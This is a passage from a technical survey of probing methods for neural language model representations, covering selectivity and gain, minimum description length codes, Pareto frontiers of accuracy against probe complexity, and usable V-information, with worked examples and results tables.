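|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity in accuracy and gain in cross-entropy | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Selectivity in accuracy and selectivity in cross-entropy | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Gain in accuracy and gain in cross-entropy | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

All nine correlations are close to zero. Zhu and Rudzicz still say that the two criteria "highly agree", because the correlations in the top row are about as high as those in the other two, which they regard as strong baselines. The lower two rows show that even a single criterion ranks probes very differently depending on whether one measures it in accuracy or in cross-entropy. This is less surprising given that the four probes in the noun–verb example had identical accuracy and very different cross-entropies. Comparing selectivity and gain directly, both in cross-entropy, would have tested the theoretical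 claim better, but their table does not include that comparison.

The criteria did agree on some broad points. By both, probes did better with a small amount of weight decay, and probes with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units tended to do better than larger probes or linear ones. Stopping training before about 24,000 steps could make probes worse by either measure.

The two criteria can still disagree about a probe because their baselines require different kinds of learning. The gain's baseline probe learns real tags and can generalise between words with similar vectors, while selectivity's baseline probe has to memorise each word's label. A probe with little capacity may therefore have a small KL_word and a large KL_control, which would give it a low gain and a high selectivity.

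## Description length as a measure of a probe's effort

Selectivity and gain both judge a probe by comparing it with a second probe. Description length needs only one, because it adds the effort of learning the probe to the probe's errors, measuring both in bits. The measure comes from the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Grünwald and Roos (2019) summarise the principle in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* as the idea that the shortest description of a set of data provides the best explanation of it. Voita and Titov (2020) used this principle to score probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*.

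### Sending labels to someone who has the vectors

Voita and Titov imagine a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Both have a network's vector for every word in a corpus, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, she can use a uniform code, which takes log₂ K bits per label for K possible labels. With 45 part-of-speech tags, that is 5.49 bits per word.

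A probe makes the message shorter. If Alice and Bob have the same probe, an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a label to which the probe assigns probability p. A label with probability 0.9 takes 0.15 bits, and one with probability 0.01 takes 6.64 bits. The average number of bits per label is the probe's cross-entropy.

But Bob does not have the probe. Alice trained it on the labels he has not yet received, so she must either send him the probe or give him a way to build it. The *codelength* is the total number of bits she sends, including the bits this takes.

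Codelength differs from mutual information because it includes the bits needed to convey the probe. A representation with little information about the tags can't have a short code, since no code can average fewer than H(T|R) bits per label. But the code can still be long when the representation has complete information about the tags. For example, the enciphered text in the lossless-encoding problem determines every tag, but Alice would have to send Bob a probe that breaks the cipher before he could use the text.

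### The variational code

The most direct method is a two-part code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights and then the labels. Voita and Titov's main probe has 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units, or about two million weights. Sending these in full, at 32 bits each, would take 66 million bits, far more than the 5.2 million that a uniform code needs for all 950,028 tags in the training data.

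The *variational code* saves bits by sending each weight only as precisely as the labels require. Before Alice looks at the labels, she and Bob agree on a prior α, a probability distribution over possible weights. Training then produces a second distribution, β, which is narrow for weights that have to be exact and wide for weights that can vary without much harm. The codelength is

KL(β‖α) + E_β[−Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ)]

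Here θ stands for the probe's weights, xᵢ for the vector of word i, and yᵢ for its label. The first term is the description length of the probe, which is again a KL divergence, but between two distributions over weights. The second term is the description length of the labels, averaged over weights drawn from β.

Suppose the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If β for that weight has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the weight takes 3.3 bits to encode. If a standard deviation of 0.5 is precise enough, it takes 1.2 bits. A weight whose β is the same as its prior takes no bits. Training minimises the total number of bits for the weights and the labels, so extra precision helps only if it saves more bits on the labels than it adds for the weights. Voita and Titov chose priors that favour removing whole neurons, so training also prunes the probe.

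### The online code

With the *online code*, also called the prequential code, Alice never sends the weights. She and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its random starting weights and its training procedure. Alice sends a first block of labels using a uniform code. Both train the probe on that block, and Alice uses the trained probe to encode the second block. They retrain on both blocks, use the new probe for the third, and continue until Bob has all the labels. Bob always has the same probe as Alice because he trains it in the same way on the same data.

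If the blocks end at labels t₁, t₂, …, t_S, where t_S is the last label, then

codelength = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their vectors)

The sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1, and θᵢ stands for the weights after training on the first tᵢ labels. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) explains that researchers use blocks because the exact version of the code would require training a new model after every label.

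Suppose 1,000 words have binary labels, and Alice sends the labels in blocks of 100, 100, 300 and 500. The table compares how many bits she needs with two representations, A and B.

| Labels in block | Labels used to train the probe | A: bits per label | A: cost | B: bits per label | B: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.4 | 40 | 1 | 100 |
| 300 | 200 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.6 | 180 |
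| 500 | 500 | 0.1 | 50 | 0.1 | 50 |
| Total | | | 220 | | 430 |

The final loss is the same for both representations, so an ordinary comparison of trained probes would find no difference. But B's code is almost twice as long, because the probe needed 500 examples of B to reach a loss it reached with 200 examples of A.

Voita and Titov estimate how many bits describe the probe by subtracting from the total the bits needed to send the labels if Bob already had a probe trained on all the data. If that probe's loss is also 0.1 bits per label, the labels account for 100 bits with either representation. The probe accounts for the other 120 bits with A and 330 with B.

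The two codes replace restrictions that earlier researchers chose by hand. Hewitt and Liang made probes smaller, and the variational code does this automatically by counting the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. Zhang and Bowman gave probes less data, whereas the online code combines results from a range of training sizes. In Voita and Titov's experiments, the training sets grew from 0.1% of the data to 50%, roughly doubling each time, so the last probe encoded the other half of the labels.

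### Codelengths for real and random labels

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment on ELMo, using the default MLP with two hidden layers, which had been the least selective of the default tagging probes. They also included layer 0, ELMo's context-free word vector. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the real tags and the second is for the control labels. Codelengths are in kilobits. The last two columns list the inputs and the units in each hidden layer that remained after the variational code pruned the probe.

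| Layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code | Online code | Pruned probe, real tags | Pruned probe, control labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 | 406–33–49 | 427–214–137 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 | 664–55–35 | 824–272–260 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 | 750–75–41 | 815–308–481 |

On layer 1, the probe was only 5.6 points less accurate on the control labels than on the real tags, but the variational code for the control labels was more than five times as long. After pruning, the probe kept about 40,000 weights for the real tags and 307,000 for the control labels, counting all the connections between the remaining units.

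On layer 0, accuracy was higher for the control labels but the code was shorter for the real tags. Both results are valid, although Voita and Titov describe codelength as correct here and accuracy as wrong. Layer 0 has no information about the rest of the sentence, which the real tags depend on and the control labels do not. A probe can therefore predict the control labels more accurately from these vectors, but it has to learn much more to do so.

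Much of that learning is unavoidable. Bob can't infer the control labels from the vectors alone, so Alice has to send the label of each word type at least once. If the corpus has V word types and each control label has entropy H(C), any code for the whole corpus must average at least V × H(C) bits. With 40,000 word types and 4 bits per label, the minimum would be 160 kilobits, whatever the network or probe. Since the control code is bound to be long, the short code for the real tags is the more informative result.

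The code for the control task gets longer from layer 0 to layer 2, which agrees with Hewitt and Liang's finding that word identity becomes harder to read. The code for the real tags is shorter on layer 1 than on layer 2, but this doesn't show that layer 1 represents parts of speech better, because easier access to word identity would also shorten the code.

### Stability across probe designs

Voita and Titov tested ten probe designs, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On layer 0, only the two smallest designs were more accurate on the real tags than on the control labels; the other eight were more accurate on the control labels. All ten gave a shorter code for the real tags. The length of the variational code for the real tags ranged only from 159 to 163 kilobits across the designs.

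Codelengths for the control labels varied more. On the same layer, they ranged from 254 to 336 kilobits under the variational code and from 275 to 438 under the online code, and the smallest probes had the longest codes. These differences never reversed the comparison with the real tags.

The order of ELMo's two upper layers by code length was also stable. The variational code for the real tags took 82–85 kilobits on layer 1 and 99–103 on layer 2. The order by accuracy was less stable and changed with the random seed. Layer 1 scored 97.48% and layer 2 scored 97.31% with one seed, but they scored 97.38% and 97.48% with another.

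Voita and Titov conclude that MDL makes a search for probe settings unnecessary. Their results support this for MLPs of different sizes, but none of the ten designs they tested was linear. The results therefore don't cover the choice between a linear probe and an MLP, which made the largest difference to selectivity in Hewitt and Liang's experiments.

### Trained and random networks

Voita and Titov also used seven edge-probing tasks to compare ELMo with a copy that had the same layer 0 but random matrices in place of all the weights above it. The table gives codelengths in kilobits, with the trained network first and the random one second.

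| Task | Layer 0, variational | Layer 1, variational | Layer 2, variational | Layer 1, online | Layer 2, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 483 | 209 / 273 | 252 / 273 | 192 / 294 | 216 / 294 |
| Type of phrase | 1181 | 603 / 877 | 719 / 875 | 570 / 1081 | 680 / 1074 |
| Dependency label | 158 | 80 / 103 | 94 / 103 | 74 / 106 | 82 / 106 |
| Named entity | 40 | 27 / 34 | 30 / 34 | 27 / 35 | 26 / 35 |
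| Semantic role | 411 | 228 / 306 | 272 / 306 | 212 / 365 | 245 / 363 |
| Coreference | 57.4 | 50.3 / 54.5 | 56.8 / 54.3 | 51 / 65 | 55 / 65 |
| Relation between nouns | 11.5 | 8.0 / 9.7 | 8.4 / 9.7 | 8.8 / 11.8 | 8.6 / 11.7 |

The trained network had the shorter code in 27 of the 28 comparisons. The exception was the variational code for layer 2 on coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The online code for that layer was shorter for the trained network, and an ordinary probe was more accurate on the trained layer than on the random one (92.2% against 90.4%). The pruned variational probe was slightly less accurate on the trained layer (90.29% against 90.45%), so it apparently failed to learn something that the ordinary probe had learned. A measured codelength is only an upper limit on the shortest possible one, so a long code may reflect poor training.

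Voita and Titov write that the random network gained at most half as much from context as the trained one. Their figures for tagging under the variational code do not support this. The compression ratio, which is the uniform codelength divided by the actual one, was 23.4 on layer 0, 41.4 on the random layer 1 and 54.0 on the trained layer 1. The random layer's gain over layer 0 was therefore 59% of the trained layer's, and on layer 2 it was 85%.

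Codelength also seems unlikely to separate trained networks from random ones better than accuracy does. Tagging accuracy on layer 1 was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the random one, so the random network's error rate was almost twice as high (4.3% against 2.2%). Its variational code was only 31% longer, and its online code 53% longer. In all seven tasks, the layer 1 error rates of the two networks differed by a larger proportion than their variational codelengths did. The control tasks are better evidence for the advantages of MDL, because accuracy and codelength gave opposite orders there.

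### Dependence on the prior

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues object that codelength depends on the choice of prior. They argue that even for a linear probe, a researcher can "hack" the prior so that it favours probes nobody would intuitively consider simple.

The enciphered text gives an extreme example of this. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on a prior that gives probability ½ to a probe that breaks the cipher and tags the words. Sending that probe would take one bit. The real tags would then have a very short code, while the control labels would still have a long one, because Alice and Bob choose the prior before the researcher draws the labels. So even when the two codelengths differ greatly, the knowledge of grammar could have come from the prior.

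Voita and Titov's experiments were less extreme, since their priors only favored fewer neurons in general. A different general-purpose prior would probably not close the gap between 85 and 470 kilobits on layer 1, but it might well affect closer comparisons, such as 85 kilobits on layer 1 against 103 on layer 2.

The online code has no explicit prior, but it does not escape the objection. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out that a family of probability distributions does not by itself determine a code. In the online code, the missing part is the training procedure, which decides what the probe will predict after each block. Grünwald and Roos give an example in which the procedure is exactly equivalent to a prior. To predict a series of binary labels without any vectors, Alice and Bob could estimate the probability that the next label is 1 as

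(number of 1s so far + ½) / (number of labels so far + 1)

The resulting online code is identical to the code obtained from a standard prior, Jeffreys' prior, over the unknown probability. Without the added ½, the estimated probability of a 0 after two 1s would be zero, and encoding a 0 would take infinitely many bits.

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) addresses the arbitrary choice of prior with *universal* two-part codes, whose minimum codelengths are the same up to an additive constant. The constant matters less as the dataset grows and the codes get longer, but it could still exceed the 18-kilobit difference between two layers of ELMo.

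Pimentel and colleagues prefer to report accuracy and complexity separately, and they add measures of complexity that don't require a prior.

### Dependence on the size of the dataset

In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) raise a different problem, which is that the representation with the shortest code can change as the dataset grows. They plot a probe's expected loss on new data against the number of training examples, n. An ordinary probe score is the height of this curve at one value of n. Codelength is the area under the curve from zero to n, while mutual information depends on the height the curve approaches with unlimited data.

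They illustrate the problem with strings of d random bits, each labeled by whether the number of 1s at certain secret positions is odd or even. One representation is the string itself, and the other is a single bit that equals the label except for occasional random errors. With the noisy bit, a probe does well almost immediately but never becomes perfect. With the full string, a learner that treats each example as an equation can work out the secret positions after about d examples and then makes no mistakes.

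Suppose d is 100 and the noisy bit is wrong 10% of the time. Once the probe has learned this error rate, encoding the labels from the noisy bit takes 0.469 bits per label. Encoding them from the full string takes 1 bit for each example that provides a new equation and none for the others, so the total never exceeds 100 bits. After 100 examples, the noisy bit gives a much shorter code, at 47 bits against about 99. After 1,000 examples, it gives a longer one, at 469 bits against 100. The two codes are the same length at about 213 examples.

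Whitney and colleagues found a similar reversal when they tagged words using ELMo's layers. The table gives codelengths in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Training examples | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 474,838 | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |

Layer 0 had the shortest code on the small dataset and the longest on the large one. The probe could not learn the task well from 461 examples on any layer, but codelength still produced a ranking of the layers.

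Whitney and colleagues avoid such premature rankings by fixing a target loss ε and measuring what a probe needs to reach it. Let L(i) be a probe's expected loss on new data after training on i examples.

- The *ε sample complexity* is the smallest i for which L(i) ≤ ε.
- The *surplus description length* is the sum of max(0, L(i) − ε) over all i from 1 to infinity. It is the extra cost of encoding labels while the probe learns, compared with a predictor whose loss is always ε.

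In the example with 1,000 binary labels, suppose the target is 0.1 bits and the loss is constant within each block. With A, the probe reaches the target after 200 examples, and the surplus is 100 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.3 = 120 bits. With B, it needs 500 examples, and the surplus is 90 + 90 + 150 = 330 bits. If the target were 0.05 bits, neither probe would reach it, and the experiment would give only lower bounds.

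To reach the target of 0.1 nats, the probe needed about 238,000 examples on ELMo's layer 1 and 475,000 on layer 2. On layer 0, it did not reach it even with all the data. The small dataset showed only that every layer required more than 461 examples.

The choice of ε can also change which of two representations ranks higher. In the example with secret positions, the noisy bit is better if the target is 0.5 bits, because a probe trained on it reaches that loss after a few examples. If the target is 0.1 bits, a probe on the noisy bit never reaches it, and the full string is better. Both measures are infinite if the target is below the uncertainty that remains even with unlimited data. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw inputs and using its validation loss as ε. They acknowledge that their measures still depend on the learning algorithm, including the probe's architecture,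 so the difficulty about priors remains.

They wanted to find the representation that requires the fewest labels to learn a new task. Someone who wants to know what a network encodes can still use an ordinary codelength, provided the comparison has the same result at several dataset sizes.

### MDL in recent work

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, made surplus description length easier to compute. They subtract the loss that the trained model actually achieves on test data, in place of a target or the best possible loss:

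excess description length = online codelength − n × final test loss

For the two representations above, this again gives 120 and 330 bits if the final test loss is 0.1. Donoway and colleagues apply the measure to fine-tuning, the further training of a language model on a particular task. As with probes, the question is whether fine-tuning draws out an ability the model already had or teaches it a new one. They also prove that the expected excess is zero when every example has its own independent random label.

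Researchers still use MDL in probing. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) adopts it because ordinary probes can score similarly on random and real representations. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (Astrach and Pinter, 2025) uses the online code to study small transformers that inflect words, for example by turning *hug* into *hugged*. It probes their vectors for features of speech sounds in seven languages and reports compression ratios. Vowel harmony, the rule in languages such as Turkish that a word's vowels must share certain features, was easier to extract from the encoder's contextual vectors than from the vectors of individual sounds.

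Each language has few distinct sounds, so Astrach and Pinter pooled vectors from several training runs and oversampled them by a factor of three. Repeated examples can shorten an online code even if the representation has no regularity. If every vector occurs three times and the probe memorises each label, only a third of the labels are new, and the compression ratio could approach 3. As a control, they shuffled the labels and found ratios below 1 throughout. This rules out memorisation of copies only if all copies of a vector still shared a label after the shuffle.

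In *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026) applied the online code to a model that forecasts time series. They gave the model pure sine waves and trained linear probes to tell whether the frequency was above or below a threshold. In all four decoder blocks, the code was close to 100% shorter than a uniform code. The reduction was smaller at the output layer, especially for low frequencies.

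Pagani and colleagues saved no bits on their control labels, which they take as confirmation that the probe was selective. But they drew a separate random label for each example, so the control could not measure memorisation.

Pagani and colleagues then tested whether the model used the information. They removed all linear traces of the distinction between high and low frequencies from its layers and had it continue the waves. The root-mean-square error in frequency rose from 137.7 Hz to at most 140.8 Hz, and removing the information from the output layer alone reduced the error to 134.3 Hz. This is a weak test because the model was accurate only up to about 25 Hz even before the removal. Still, the very short codes did not correspond to a large effect on the model's output.

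The same code can score explanations of a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) studied methods that give each word of a prompt an importance score. A probe had to predict whether the language model had taken its answer from a supplied passage or from memory, using the five highest scores in the passage. Sun and colleagues measured the online codelength per prediction alongside an estimate of mutual information, which they considered prone to overfitting because it does not penalise complexity. The two measures showed similar trends across the four explanation methods, so the penalty made little difference to the comparison.

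## Reporting accuracy and complexity together

*Pareto Probing*, by Pimentel and colleagues, proposes training many probes of varying complexity on each representation and comparing all the results, rather than looking for a single best probe. Three of the four researchers had also co-written the paper that argued for using the most accurate probe, but here they accept that accuracy is not enough.

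A researcher who cares only about accuracy ends up measuring how much information the sentence contains about the tag, because the vectors contain just as much, and the work becomes ordinary research on taggers.

Considering only simplicity leads to an equally odd result: the simplest probes work best with one-hot vectors, which no network had to learn. This is because a very simple probe can use little besides the word's identity, which one-hot vectors provide. An earlier experiment found BERT ahead of ELMo for linear probes of every rank, but Pimentel and colleagues point out that it left out one-hot vectors.

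### Frontiers and hypervolumes

One probe *dominates* another if it is at least as accurate and at least as simple, and better in one of these respects. The *Pareto frontier* consists of the probes that no other probe dominates. Suppose a researcher trains three probes on one representation, with complexity measured on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Probe | Complexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.6 |
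| B | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.8 |

B dominates C, but neither A nor B dominates the other, so the frontier consists of A and B. Which of the two is better depends on the preferences of whoever has to choose, as Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020) explain in *The Hypervolume Indicator*.

The *hypervolume* summarises a frontier in one number, the area of the region that the frontier dominates, up to a fixed reference point. Here the reference point is a complexity of 1 and an accuracy of 0. Probe A dominates a rectangle 0.9 wide and 0.6 high, with an area of 0.54. B adds a strip 0.6 wide and 0.3 high, with an area of 0.18, and C adds nothing, so the hypervolume is 0.72.

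The choice of reference point can change which representation scores higher. Suppose a second representation has one probe on its frontier, with complexity 0.1 and accuracy 0.8, so its hypervolume is also 0.72. If the researcher sets the maximum complexity to 2 and divides each area by that maximum, the first representation scores higher, 0.81 to 0.76. With a maximum of 0.5, the second scores higher, 0.64 to 0.54. Some measures of complexity have no natural maximum, so the researcher has to pick one. Pimentel and colleagues advise against reporting hypervolumes without the curves.

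### Rank, nuclear norm and memorised labels

Two of their measures apply to linear probes. A probe's matrix stretches vectors by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its *singular values*. The *rank* is the number of singular values above zero, and the *nuclear norm* is their sum. A matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 0 has rank 2 and nuclear norm 4. To limit the rank, Pimentel and colleagues write the matrix as a product of two smaller ones, as Hewitt and Liang did. To limit the norm, they add a penalty to the training objective:

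cross-entropy on the training data + λ × nuclear norm

Raising λ produces simpler and usually less accurate probes, which trace out the frontier.

The nuclear norm depends on the scale of the vectors. If a network's vectors were all ten times as long, a probe could make the same predictions with every entry of its matrix divided by ten. This would leave its rank unchanged but divide its nuclear norm by ten. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a general reason to avoid such measures. They prove that, under certain conditions, two networks with identical output scores have final-layer vectors that differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. A family of probes should therefore offer the same predictions after any such change of coordinates. Limiting the rank meets this requirement, but limiting the nuclear norm does not.

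The third measure works for probes of any architecture. The researcher shuffles the labels among all the tokens in the training data, trains the probe on them, and records its accuracy on that same data. This accuracy measures how many arbitrary labels for individual tokens the probe can memorise. A control task instead gives each word the same label wherever it appears and scores the probe on test data, so it measures how well the probe memorises labels for words. In a second version of the shuffled-label measure, Pimentel and colleagues also shuffle the words, so that the probe can't exploit regularities in real sentences.

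Like control accuracy, this score depends on the representation. Suppose shuffling labels one token of *blind* as a noun and another as a verb. FastText gives both tokens the same vector, so no probe can predict both labels. BERT gives them different vectors, so a large enough MLP can memorise both labels. The same MLP may therefore count as more complex on BERT than on fastText.

### Tagging results under three measures

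Pimentel and colleagues tested these measures on tagging in five languages. For each language and representation, they trained 50 linear probes with different values of λ, 50 with different limits on rank, and 50 probes with up to five hidden layers for the shuffled-label measure. They capped the nuclear norm at 400. Each cell lists the hypervolumes for multilingual BERT, fastText and one-hot vectors.

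| Language | Nuclear norm | Rank | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.85 / 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.78 / 0.76 / 0.74 | 0.71 / 0.70 / 0.57 |
| English | 0.91 / 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.80 / 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.79 / 0.75 / 0.70 |
| Finnish | 0.86 / 0.90 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.78 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.71 / 0.59 |
| Marathi | 0.80 / 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.70 / 0.62 | 0.50 / 0.57 / 0.45 |
| Turkish | 0.84 / 0.88 / 0.81 | 0.75 / 0.76 / 0.70 | 0.67 / 0.69 / 0.52 |

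Under the nuclear norm, fastText and one-hot vectors together dominated BERT in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, meaning that at every value of the norm, one or the other gave a more accurate probe than BERT. Neither dominated BERT alone, and one-hot vectors had a smaller hypervolume than BERT in all three languages.

One-hot vectors succeed at low norms partly because of an artefact. Pimentel and colleagues froze the other representations but trained the one-hot vectors along with the probe, in effect giving each word its own adjustable vector. The penalty covers only the probe's matrix, so training can store information about each word in its vector without increasing the penalty, and can lengthen the vectors to keep the matrix small.

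The shuffled-label measure does count what these vectors can memorise, and this changes how they rank. Under the nuclear norm, one-hot vectors beat fixed random word vectors in every language (0.84 to 0.58 in Basque, for example). With shuffled labels, one-hot vectors lost to the random vectors in four languages and tied in English.

In some languages, whether BERT or fastText led also depended on the measure. In Basque and Finnish, fastText led only under the nuclear norm, and in Marathi it led only with shuffled labels. BERT led under all three measures in English, and fastText led under all three in Turkish.

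### The case for harder tasks

BERT had greatly improved results on difficult language tasks, but it did no better than word vectors at tagging. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the task. A dictionary of each word's most common tag scored 86% in English and between 72% and 87% in the other languages, which leaves little room for what a network has learned about context to improve the score. Probes with little capacity to memorise also tagged about as well as those with a lot, so the frontiers showed hardly any trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

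A second common task, labelling the relation between a word and a given head, was somewhat harder. The dictionary method scored 58–68%, and BERT slightly outperformed fastText in most comparisons.

They therefore recommend full dependency parsing, in which the probe finds every word's head. Their probe passes each vector through two MLPs, one for the word's role as a head and one for its role as a dependent, and scores every pair of words with a matrix. Parsers of this type normally include an LSTM that reads the sentence, but the researchers removed it so that any information about context had to come from the vectors. To measure complexity, they shuffled the heads within each sentence. The table gives the hypervolumes.

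| Language | BERT | FastText | One-hot | Random word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| English | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Finnish | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Marathi | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Turkish | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

In English, BERT's lead over fastText grew from 0.04 on tagging to 0.17 on parsing. Marathi is the exception, with BERT slightly behind fastText and barely ahead of random vectors. This may be because the Marathi corpus has only about 3,000 training tokens. A probe can fairly easily memorise shuffled labels for so few tokens, especially when each has its own vector, so even modest probes on BERT would count as complex. The Marathi tagging results fit this explanation, since BERT led under the two measures that don't involve memorising.

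A large gap between BERT and fastText on parsing is weaker evidence of syntax than it seems. In "the dog saw the cat", fastText gives both tokens of *the* the same vector, so the parser must choose the same head for both and get at least one wrong. BERT could avoid this error just by encoding each word's position. An untrained transformer would be a fairer baseline because it also receives positions.

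*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) provides such a baseline by resetting BERT's weights to random values but keeping its trained word vectors. With an MLP probe, accuracy fell from 90.3% to 86.5% on tagging and from 76.7% to 54.1% on parsing. Positions alone can't explain the 22.6-point gap on parsing, so for harder tasks this baseline gives better evidence than the comparison with word vectors.

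Harder tasks do not solve the problem with the simplest probes, though. When Pimentel and colleagues measured the complexity of linear parsing probes by their nuclear norm, the least complex probes again did best with one-hot vectors as input.

### What a complexity measure describes

Pimentel and colleagues recommend stating whether any measure of complexity describes a family of probes or a particular trained probe. They also recommend stating whether it concerns *capacity*, meaning which functions the weights could represent, or *bias*, meaning which of those functions training tends to find.

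A limit on rank restricts the capacity of a probe family, because training cannot produce a matrix of higher rank. A penalty on the nuclear norm leaves every matrix possible but biases training towards those with a small norm, and the norm is a property of the trained probe. Shuffled labels and control tasks estimate the capacity of a family, but the estimate also depends on how the researcher trains the probe. For example, an MLP with 1,000 hidden units could represent a long list of arbitrary labels, but training it with strong weight decay might never produce the weights needed to do so.

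The distinction between a probe family and a trained probe matters because the original question is about one trained probe. A score on shuffled labels, like a control score, shows only what a probe of that design could have memorised.

Researchers also have to decide which trained weights belong to the probe. Cao and colleagues compared the accuracy-complexity frontiers of an MLP and a *subnetwork probe*, which learns which of BERT's weights to set to zero, measuring complexity in bits. The simplest subnetwork probe keeps or removes each of BERT's 72 weight matrices whole, which takes 72 bits. It remained accurate on tagging and parsing, whereas the MLP's accuracy fell sharply below about 20,000 bits.

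But both probes also had a trained output layer that the count leaves out. For tagging, this layer is a full linear classifier, so the 72 bits measure only what the probe adds to an ordinary linear probe. Leaving out this layer is the same kind of choice as leaving out the trained one-hot vectors. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, raises a similar question about methods that infer parse trees from a network's attention weights without training anything. These methods seem simple, unless one counts the complexity of the parsing algorithm.

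### Whether a frontier settles the dispute

If one representation is more accurate at every level of complexity, it ranks first wherever the researcher sets the complexity limit, and under any rescaling of complexity that keeps the probes in the same order. When the frontiers cross, researchers can still rank the representations by hypervolume, but rescaling can change the ranking. In the example where two representations tied at a hypervolume of 0.72, squaring every complexity score keeps the probes in the same order but raises the first representation's hypervolume to 0.85 and the second's to 0.79.

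Changing the complexity measure can reorder the probes, and the results for Basque, Finnish and Marathi show that this matters in practice. Using the frontier therefore shifts much of the dispute from which probe to choose to which complexity measure to choose. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of measure affects the findings and that how to measure a probe's complexity is an open problem.

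Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, object to this dependence and use Bayesian *evidence* to choose the complexity. The evidence for a type of probe is the probability it gives to the real labels before training, averaged over the weights its prior allows. Suppose four words have the tags noun, noun, verb, verb. A type of probe that can only give all four words the same tag has evidence of zero. One that spreads its probability evenly over all 16 possible labellings has evidence of 1/16. One that spreads it evenly over only four labellings, including the right one, has evidence of 1/4 and is therefore chosen.

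This removes the separate complexity scale, but the result still depends on the researcher's choices. The negative logarithm of the evidence is a codelength (2 bits for the winning probe here and 4 for the more flexible one), so the objection about priors applies again. Immer and colleagues considered linear probes and MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 100 units, and their results are relative to that set. Still, they found that fastText beat BERT on every word-level task in Turkish. This agrees with the Turkish frontiers under all three measures, so it is probably not an artefact of any one measure. They attribute fastText's advantage to the way it builds vectors from parts of words, which suits a language that forms words by stringing suffixes together.

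Researchers usually report less than the full frontier of accuracy and complexity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends simple probes, random baselines and description length. Some researchers check two points on the frontier, a linear and a non-linear probe. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports that non-linear probes were more accurate than linear ones, but the ranking of two models and the pattern across layers stayed the same. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), which probes language models for the type of opponent they face in a game, both kinds of probe became less accurate as the inference required more steps. Such checks make it less likely that a trend depends on the probe's complexity, but both probes could still be using the same shortcut.

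Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, describe the frontier as a compromise between the two sides and propose using a single family of probes, those with the same architecture as the part of the network that reads the vectors, such as an attention head. This removes the need for a general scale of complexity, but the result shows only what that part of the network could extract.

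## Information usable by a limited reader

To measure what one kind of reader could extract from a representation, researchers need a definition of information that depends on the reader, which may be a probe, a later layer of the network or a person. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines *V-information* as the number of bits by which a representation reduces uncertainty for a reader who can use only predictors from a stated family V.

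### Predictive families and V-information

A *predictive family* V is a set of functions that turn a vector, or no input at all, into probabilities for the labels. The set of all linear probes with a softmax is one example. Xu and colleagues require that a reader can always ignore the input. If some member of V can output certain probabilities, V must also contain a member that outputs them whatever the input. Linear probes meet this condition because, with the matrix set to zero, the offsets alone determine the probabilities.

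Let f[r](t) be the probability that predictor f gives to tag t after receiving vector r, and let ∅ stand for no input. The two *V-entropies* and the V-information are

H_V(T) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](t)]

H_V(T|R) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[r](t)]

I_V(R→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R)

(Strictly, each minimum is an infimum, a value that members of V may approach without reaching.)

A predictor's cross-entropy is H(T|R) plus its KL divergence from the true probabilities. If V contains every predictor, one of them gives the true probabilities and has a KL of zero, so H_V(T|R) equals H(T|R). By the same reasoning H_V(T) equals H(T), and V-information becomes mutual information. For a smaller family that can still output the overall frequencies of the tags,

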